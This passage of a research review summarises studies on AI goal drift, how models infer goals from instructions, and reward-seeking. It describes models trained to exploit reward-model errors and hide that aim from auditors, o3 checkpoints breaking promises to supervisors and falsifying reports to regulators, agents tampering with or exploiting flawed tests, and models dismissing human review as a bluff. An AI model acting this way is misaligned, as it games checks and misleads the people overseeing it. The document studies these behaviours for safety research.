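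When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. They suggest that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, a form of in-context learning, but call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies random text also can't place trades, and the scoring counts that as drift.

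In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. When the goal was profit and the pressure was towards lower emissions, all of them showed almost no drift over 30 periods. The researchers then had each model take over partway through a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason before answering resisted better, though some recognized the right goal and still failed to return to it fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. All the takeover runs continued the same GPT-4o mini transcript, so another transcript might have affected the models differently.

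After a transcript that included a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the right portfolio within ten periods. Most other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

Two further tests show that the models differ in how they choose among sources of instruction. In one, the system prompt asked for profit and the user's first message asked for low emissions. In the other, a model pursued profit for 15 periods, and then, without announcing the change, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions.

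| Model | System prompt against user's message | Rewritten system prompt against the model's own earlier trades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Follows the system prompt | Adopts the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Usually follows the system prompt | Keeps the old goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Follows the user | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning | Follows the user | Keeps the old goal |

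These four models show all four possible combinations, so a single stored level of obedience to the system prompt can't explain the results. Claude probably inferred its goal from the record of its own trades. In the second test, it kept pursuing profit under a prompt that asked for something else, but it adopted the new goal with extended reasoning switched on. It also readily gave up profit when a user asked it to. An experimenter who saw only the second test might instead conclude that Claude's weights contain a goal of making profits.

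In a second setting, a hospital emergency room, the prompt told agents to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Most of the newer models kept doing so even when messages urged them to put the sickest first and critical patients could die waiting. If training has given these models a preference for treating the sickest first, the prompt overrode it. But the experiments didn't include an instruction to treat the sickest first, so they can't show whether the models would have followed that rule more faithfully.

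### Instructions against trained values

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents system-prompt constraints favouring one side or the other of three trade-offs: usefulness of data against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security. For example, one constraint required the agent to export user records with names attached, under an authorized agreement, and the opposite constraint required it to anonymize them. In half the experiments, the code comments included arguments against the constraint. Three models each completed ten runs of every combination, with 12 programming requests per run. A program checked the code for violations.

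When the constraint favoured raw data and the comments favoured privacy, GPT-5 mini never violated the constraint without the comments but did so almost constantly with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted heavily towards privacy. Neither drifted much in the opposite direction. GPT-5 mini also abandoned an efficiency constraint in favour of security, slowly at first but in every run by the ninth request. Haiku and the third model, Grok Code Fast 1, rarely did so. On privacy, Grok showed the opposite of the usual pattern, dropping a privacy constraint when comments argued that raw data would be more useful.

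Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models hold values such as security and privacy more strongly than their opposites. The asymmetry fits a stored preference, but the comments make it harder to infer one. Some were friendly tips from a colleague, while others read like new orders, such as a mandatory notice that external auditors had found a critical breach and that exports must be anonymous from now on. An agent with no preference for privacy might obey such a notice because it seems to carry more authority than the original instruction. Legal duties also favor privacy more naturally than raw data, so it is hard to write equally strong pressure for both.

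The runs without comments avoid this problem, but in those runs of the privacy experiment the two models almost never broke a constraint. This is what one would expect if strong obedience were masking a preference. GPT-5 mini and Grok did increasingly fail to follow the convenience constraint without pressure. A second check, which used another language model to look for deliberate violations, did not confirm these cases, and the agents may have lost track of the instruction.

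Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, avoided persuasive messages altogether. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B, short descriptions of a goal it could preserve only by doing some harm, and asked it to choose. They had already estimated how important it considered each goal and how severe it considered each harm, by asking it to compare goals with goals and harms with harms. The log-odds of choosing harm were then roughly

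α + β × (importance of the goal) − γ × (severity of the harm),

with α, β and γ fitted to the data. This sum explained more than half of the variation in cases that they had not used for fitting. Raising the importance of the goal had about the same effect on the log-odds whatever the harm.

The formula suggests that the model infers its goal from the prompt, but that values learned in training and stored in its weights determine how important the goal is to it and how much it will give up to protect it. This result comes from a single, fairly old model choosing between two written options.

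### When the instruction is not the whole goal

The drift experiments treat any departure from the prompt as a failure, but users often leave out things they need. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted a requirement that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have worked out 52% from the project itself.

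The main example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries failed payments. The logs show that most timed-out payments actually went through and only the confirmation got lost, so an agent that does exactly as the owner asks will charge customers twice. The owner actually wants each order to go through with one charge. The agent can infer this only by combining the instruction with the logs.

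Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover in the project. They tested each model under three conditions. In the first two, the instruction was incomplete, and the system prompt told the model either to take it literally or to treat it as evidence. In the third, the instruction listed all five requirements. An attempt succeeded only if it met all five.

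| Model | Incomplete instruction, read literally | Incomplete instruction, read as evidence | Complete instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3% | 11% | 64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3% | 22% | 75% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 11% | 28% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 19% | 25% | 81% |

The last column shows that the models could usually do the work once they knew what it was. Reading the instruction as evidence helped, but the incomplete instruction still lowered scores by 53 to 67 percentage points across eight leading models. After up to four attempts, with a simulated user reporting what had gone wrong each time, Kimi-K3 reached 59% and GPT-5.6-Sol 30%. In an audit of 100 failures, 72 came from mishandling evidence. For example, some agents replaced a rule documented in the project with one of their own, and others acted on the user's mistaken theory even though the records contradicted it.

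The weights and the user's request were the same in the first two columns, and only the advice on how to read the request differed. The prompt can therefore supply part of the rule that turns an instruction into a goal, as well as the instruction itself.

An agent that looks for its goal in its surroundings must also ignore irrelevant instructions there. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) moved a necessary detail from each of 89 computing tasks into a file or message that the agent would come across, next to an irrelevant instruction, such as one to create an extra file. Once it had seen the missing detail, GPT-5.5 solved 85% of the tasks it was capable of, but it resisted the irrelevant instruction only 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 77% and resisted 94% of the time. In many of the failures, agents completed the user's task and also carried out the irrelevant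 instruction, so the outside text had added a goal without replacing the original one. Defences that made agents ignore such instructions tended to make them ignore the useful details too.

Given these benchmarks, the coding-agent results can be read differently. An agent that reads a notice from the auditors and starts anonymizing records has drifted by Saebo and colleagues' measure, but a shop owner might be grateful that the agent noticed evidence of a legal problem and acted on it. The right reading depends on whether the notice is genuine and on what the person who wrote the instruction would want after seeing it, and a count of violations measures neither.

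### Obedience, resistance and tests

If an agent switches from pursuing profit to pursuing low emissions when its prompt is changed to ask for that, it infers that goal from the prompt, though it may also have a stored goal of obeying prompts. Swapping one clear instruction for another can't distinguish an agent that wants to follow the instruction literally from one that wants to give the user what they need, because both will switch. The two behave differently when the instruction is incomplete or mistaken, as in the payment example. A deceptively aligned agent would also switch when given a new instruction.

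Resistance is just as ambiguous. It can come from a stored value, from the agent's history, as with Claude's old trades, or from a misread instruction. GPT-5 mini often failed to return fully to the right portfolio after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but it consistently succeeded once Menon and colleagues added a sentence saying that the budget included stocks it already held. An experimenter can test for these causes by stating the instruction more clearly and by starting the agent with an empty history. Resistance caused by a stored value should persist after both changes, and the agent should be unusually compliant when the instruction favors that value.

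Sometimes an agent seems to resist only because it never reached the decision. Jaipersaud and Creager separate these cases from real resistance by writing the rate of harmful actions as the probability that the agent resolves the conflict, multiplied by the probability that it then chooses harm. A rate of 10% could mean that the agent always decides and chooses harm one time in ten, or that it decides one time in five and chooses harm in half of those cases. In their simulated mailbox, where the agent had to discover the conflict by reading emails, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the agent never reached a decision.

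The agent may also recognize that it is being tested. Menon and colleagues saw explicit signs of this in some transcripts. They speculate that a model that suspects a test might follow the user's latest message to show how adaptable it is, even when the system prompt should take priority. It could equally stick to the system prompt because it takes the pressure for a trick. Making the scenario more realistic should weaken either reaction, but an agent may not mention its suspicions, so their absence from a transcript is only weak evidence that it had none.

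The same difficulty affects experiments on what a model believes about its grader. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards might change those beliefs, but the model might equally treat the statement as an instruction or as a sign that it is being tested.

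## Changing what a language model believes its grader rewards

A *grader* is whatever scores a model's outputs, whether in training, testing before release or monitoring afterwards. Researchers can change what a model believes its grader rewards by training the belief into its weights instead of stating it in the prompt. In *synthetic document finetuning*, they generate thousands of articles, memos and forum posts that treat a claim as fact, then train the model to predict the text. The model can later recall the claim even when its prompt doesn't mention it.

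### A model trained to please reward models

Developers often train chat models with a *reward model*, a second network that scores each answer by imitating human judgements. Reward models make systematic errors. A chat model that had learned about these errors could exploit them for higher scores, even if it had also learned that users would dislike the results.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to exploit errors in reward models. They were building a *model organism*, a model with a known trait that researchers can use to test detection methods. They invented 52 errors and described them in synthetic documents. For example, reward models supposedly favoured recipes containing chocolate, even where it was inappropriate, and penalized answers that recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers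 trained the model on these documents, then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make it exploit 47 of the errors. They left the other five out of both the examples and the reward.

The researchers measured how often the model exploited each error when it had the opportunity. The documents alone made little difference. During the second stage of training, the model began to exploit both the 47 errors and the other five more often. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself, which a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes would not produce. Two other ways of choosing the five gave similar results. Without the documents, the model showed these behaviours much less, so it was evidently using what it had learned from them.

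The model might still have learned only to do whatever those particular documents described, so a second experiment used errors that the documents had never mentioned. The researchers put several news articles in the prompt, one of which reported a newly discovered error of reward models, such as a fondness for code formatting. They then asked about a different article. When the question was about solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. To check that the model wasn't merely suggestible, the researchers also tried articles about the biases of other judges, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The original model and the one trained only on documents responded about equally to both kinds of article. As the second stage of training went on, the model increasingly favoured the biases of reward models over those of other judges.

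These results suggest that training stored a general aim, "do what reward models rate highly", and that the model infers what they rate highly from whatever information it has. Marks and colleagues contrast this with learning a preference for the particular things that earned high scores in training. A model with only those preferences would keep adding chocolate but ignore a newly reported error.

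The experiment also shows that such an aim is hard to recognize from outside. The researchers trained the model to conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate. Three teams had access to the training data and found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed to find it after more than 70 researcher-hours. That team noticed many of the model's odd habits but could not rule out that developers had trained each one directly.

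In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents. In the second stage, they trained the model on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and it again exploited the five errors they had held out. When they trained it only on high-scoring answers, it generalized less well to these errors. The form of training may therefore affect whether a model acquires a general aim or a set of habits.

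Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature, a recurring pattern in the model's activations, that was active when the model exploited several different errors, for example by appending a film recommendation or quoting a country's population for no reason. The feature was also active when the model read the documents about reward models. This fits one mechanism producing many behaviours, but the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers did not edit it to see whether the behaviours changed.

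Both groups set out to create the aim, so their results show that training can produce it, but not whether ordinary training does.

### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring *reward-seeking*, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests may do so only out of a narrow habit, and a reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

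The researchers start with a choice that has no right answer, such as whether to build a list in Python with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or a longer for-loop. They also pick an authority to oppose the grader, such as users, the developer's leadership or, as a control, an invented European Union law.

They then generate two sets of documents of matching length and variety. In the first set, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the second, this is reversed. Each set contains about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what users prefer, never how AI models respond, because a model might simply imitate the behaviour described.

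The researchers train one copy of the model on each set and give both copies the same programming tasks. The prompts don't mention anyone's preference. Let R be the share of solutions that use comprehensions, written f, rather than loops, ¬f. With G for the grader and D for the opposing authority, the *grader gap* is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its solutions and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would favour the opposing authority. The whole procedure is called *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*.

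Teaching a model opposing beliefs separates explanations that a single belief would leave open. Suppose a model learns only that the grader rewards comprehensions, and starts writing them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may be trying to please users because it assumes they want the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add that the documents may simply have made comprehensions more prominent.

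| What the documents describe | Model that serves the grader | Model that serves users | Model that uses any style the documents make prominent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader wants comprehensions, users not mentioned | Comprehensions | Comprehensions, if it assumes users agree | Comprehensions |
| Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Comprehensions | Loops | A mixture |
| Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Loops | Comprehensions | The same mixture |
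| Grader gap from the two opposed sets | Positive | Negative | About zero |

The first row describes a problem Højmark and colleagues ran into. In early experiments, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then used documents to teach it that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not identify which authority the model was trying to please.

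Stating the preferences in the prompt would take much less work, but the researchers objected that the model would probably not believe an odd claim, such as that OpenAI's executives insist on for-loops. It might also recognize a conflict between authorities as a test and do what it thought the tester wanted.

### Checks on models with a known preference

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to serve the grader, one to serve users and one to serve OpenAI's leadership. The training examples came from simulated workplaces in which serving each of these authorities required different actions. The researchers told the model to serve one authority, kept the runs in which it did so, and rewrote its reasoning to remove any trace of the instruction.

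On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. For example, the version trained to serve the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On three other sets of programming tasks, the version trained to serve users still favoured the grader slightly. The original gpt-oss-120b had also favoured the grader, and training moved it towards users on all four sets. The method therefore detected the direction of the change but did not always rank the authorities as intended.

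If the documents about the grader happen to be more convincing than those about users, every model will seem more reward-seeking than it is. But if this bias stays the same from model to model, it can't explain why one has a larger gap than another. This is a reason to trust comparisons between related models more than the size of any single gap.

The three versions are also an easy test, because the researchers trained them to choose between named authorities and then measured that same behavior. A tendency that emerges from months of reinforcement learning might be less clear-cut.

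### Promises and beliefs in OpenAI's o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive points in training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. From each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three choices of programming style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference.

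Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three opposing authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The rise was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some other tasks. On one set that combined programming with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

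Programming style is harmless, so the researchers ran the same test on honesty. The model has a programming task that it can finish only with a certain editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and leaders who demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

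| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 responses, so sampling error can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, the percentages for the different beliefs were again close together for the early checkpoint and far apart for the late one.

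The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, but it had done so about as often before it saw any documents, so learning this did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. Reinforcement learning may have already led it to assume that completed tasks earn the reward, in which case the first set of documents added little new information.

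The early checkpoint has another baseline problem, because both sets of documents reduced its promise-breaking well below the original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent, regardless of who the documents said wanted it. The gap between the two copies cancels out an influence that is equal in both, but it can't show what either belief would do on its own.

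A general push towards honesty could also shrink a gap by moving both rates closer to zero. Log-odds, which Højmark and colleagues use when averaging over programming styles, partly correct for this. On that scale, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so this shrinking is not the main reason the two gaps differ.

Better memory for the documents is a more serious alternative explanation. Every checkpoint could identify the grader's preferences when asked directly, but later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often during programming tasks. On ten of the task sets, among the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning, about 1% mentioned these claims at the early checkpoint and 11% at the late one. The average grader gap still grew when the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, but this filter kept at most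 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of those ten sets.

The checkpoints also recalled the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's. A model may therefore follow the grader because it does not recall the leadership's preference, rather than because it has compared the two preferences and chosen the grader's. This measure counts both as reward-seeking, though only the second is a deliberate choice against the developer. In one response the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint did recall that the leadership demanded honesty. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, made the promise and broke it.

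### What the prompt version found

The researchers also tried putting the authorities' preferences in the prompt. The o3 checkpoints again favoured the grader, but the gap did not grow during training and often shrank. The results depended on where in the prompt the preferences appeared. The models often ignored the preferences without an added instruction to think about them. In some responses, the model treated the stated conflict as a trap and deliberately chose against the grader.

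Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't reliably rank checkpoints by it. Their argument is partly circular, since they distrust the prompt results partly because these don't show the increase they expected and found with documents. The responses that mention a trap are better evidence. The late checkpoint was also less responsive to instructions in general, which would reduce its gap even if it were more reward-seeking.

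Another experiment with prompts did find an increase. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the prompt asks for one kind of number, while a hint attaches a reward to another. A late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one. It did not do so when the hint described a cost or a loss, so it wasn't simply reacting to a conspicuous number. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning. The version of o3 that OpenAI released followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint, which suggests that safety training reduced the tendency or made it less visible.

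### Reward hacking and changing evaluators

If reward-seeking grows because training rewards a model for satisfying its grader, then rewarding a model for cheating should make reward-seeking grow more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks in a way that led them to tamper with the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on short Python problems, using the choice between comprehensions and loops, and averaged the grader gap over the three opposing authorities.

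| Model | Gap before reward-hacking training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The synthetic documents did not mention tampering with tests, so a habit of editing test files would not explain why the model changed its programming style to suit the grader. The smaller increase for Kimi K2.5 matches Redwood's impression that the training had affected it less. It may also be because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, while Kimi comes from a Chinese company. The increase was less consistent on the other tasks, especially for Kimi.

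In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) changed the evaluator instead of the model's beliefs about it. They trained language models on programming problems with flawed tests. A program could pass without solving the problem by returning an object that compared as equal to any answer, by ending the test early, or by changing the test's configuration file. After about 180 steps, when one model was cheating on 40% of problems, they copied it several times and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling the copies about the change.

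When Beigi and colleagues closed two loopholes, the copies switched to the remaining one, which accounted for 85% to 91% of their cheating. The researchers also regularly showed each copy a fixed set of cheating programs and scored whether it could recognize that a program failed the task, predict that the flawed tests would accept it, and explain why. The copies got better at explaining the remaining loophole 12 to 17 steps before they started using it more.

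Another copy received a reward based on complete, correct tests. Its rate of cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but it continued to pass all three parts of the questioning on about 73% of cheating programs. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to develop the first time. Correct rewards had suppressed the cheating without removing what the model had learned about exploiting errors.

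This learned capacity is more general than a memorized trick, but it isn't necessarily a goal, because a model can be able to cheat without having cheating as a goal. The target also changed while training was still adjusting the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a model with frozen weights would switch loopholes if its inputs indicated that the evaluator had changed. It complements the document experiments, which change what the model believes its grader rewards and then test the model without rewarding either choice.

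### Goals that depend on stored beliefs

In the grid world, the weights determined a function f that turned a signal c, the colour on the sign, into a goal. The model trained by Marks and colleagues needs another term:

g = f(c, b),

where b is what the model already believes. The function is the stored rule "do what reward models rate highly". The belief that they favour chocolate in recipes is also in the weights, and an article in the prompt can add another belief for the length of a conversation.

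The choice between "weights" and "inputs" therefore leaves out some goals. A goal can have all its content in the weights and still be inferred, because the model works out what to pursue from a belief that could change.

| Where the goal's content comes from | After a new instruction in the prompt | After documents that change beliefs about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed goal in the weights | Same goal | Same goal |
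| An instruction in the prompt | New goal | Same goal |
| A stored belief about the grader | Same goal, unless the instruction reveals what the grader wants | New goal |

A real model can combine these pure cases. Hubinger proposed in 2019 to falsify the reward an agent observes, but this would not detect the case in the bottom row if the model never observes its reward while it runs. The document method addresses the problem that remains from the theory of pointers, where an agent's goal refers to a belief that its ordinary inputs cannot change.

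The distinction matters when developers try to correct a model. If a model adds chocolate out of habit, penalizing chocolate should weaken the habit. If it adds chocolate to get a higher score from the reward model, the same penalty may only teach it that reward models no longer favour chocolate. It would then stop adding chocolate but keep looking for other errors to exploit. Højmark and colleagues raise the more general worry that training against misbehaviour may change what a reward-seeker believes without changing its goal.

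The remedy that worked in CoinRun may not work here either. Putting the coin in random places made always going right a losing strategy, but a language model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards, and does it, gets the full reward however the training tasks are varied. Developers can make the grader reward unwanted behavior less often, by improving it or with inoculation prompting. But a reward-seeking model and one that shares the developers' intentions would still earn the same reward whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

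### Side effects, weak recall and motives

The document method draws conclusions about a model from tests on a copy that has been trained further. Højmark and colleagues found that this further training had side effects. Their three versions of gpt-oss-120b chose the option favoured by their own authority in 67% to 72% of workplace tests before it, but in only 37% to 46% afterwards. That was still about three times as often as they chose either rival's option. The researchers did not compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so they could have missed other changes.

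They also ran most conditions only once. In a check on a smaller model, they repeated the training five times with different samples of documents, and the final rates stayed within four points of one another. But the samples shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more. All the evidence about growth during ordinary training comes from one run of one model.

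A small gap is hard to interpret when the model rarely recalls what it learned. On the task with the broken promise, only about 1% of Kimi K2.5's responses mentioned what it had learned about a certain style of handling errors, and it almost never used that style under any set of beliefs. That result can't show whether Kimi seeks reward from its grader. The researchers needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, and on an unfamiliar model they could not tell whether the model didn't seek reward or the documents were poor.

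A model might also realize that someone has planted the belief. The researchers scanned about 80,000 responses for signs of this and found one in which a model considered the possibility that the information was a false lead. More capable models could be harder to fool, and a scan of written reasoning can't detect doubts that a model doesn't express.

Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not reveal the model's motive, because both terminal and instrumental reward-seekers change their behaviour when they learn that the grader rewards something else. A *terminal* reward-seeker pursues the grader's approval for its own sake, while an *instrumental* one pursues it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification, as the deceptively aligned agent in the three-by-three grid does.

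The discussion under the toy experiment shows how hard it is to tell from behaviour whether a model wants immediate reward or has a secret long-term goal. One participant argued that a model with a secret long-term goal would not exploit such an obvious hint, because doing so would reveal that it was misaligned, so the late checkpoint probably cared only about its immediate reward. The experiment's author replied that such a model might reasonably expect no serious consequences, since developers rarely retrain a model from scratch over minor cheating. The author also pointed to cases where the model dismissed the threat of human review as a bluff. The model's reasoning was often so long and convoluted that it could support almost any interpretation. The author doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a long-term goal, but did not think the evidence was conclusive.

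Experimenters could separate the two motives by adapting the guarantee, proposed for the three-by-three grid, that the model would not be modified afterward. They could give both copies the same information about what the grader rewards, but teach only one that the grader's scores no longer affect the model's training or use. The two copies should then behave differently only if the model is an instrumental reward-seeker, although a model with something to hide would have good reason to doubt the claim.
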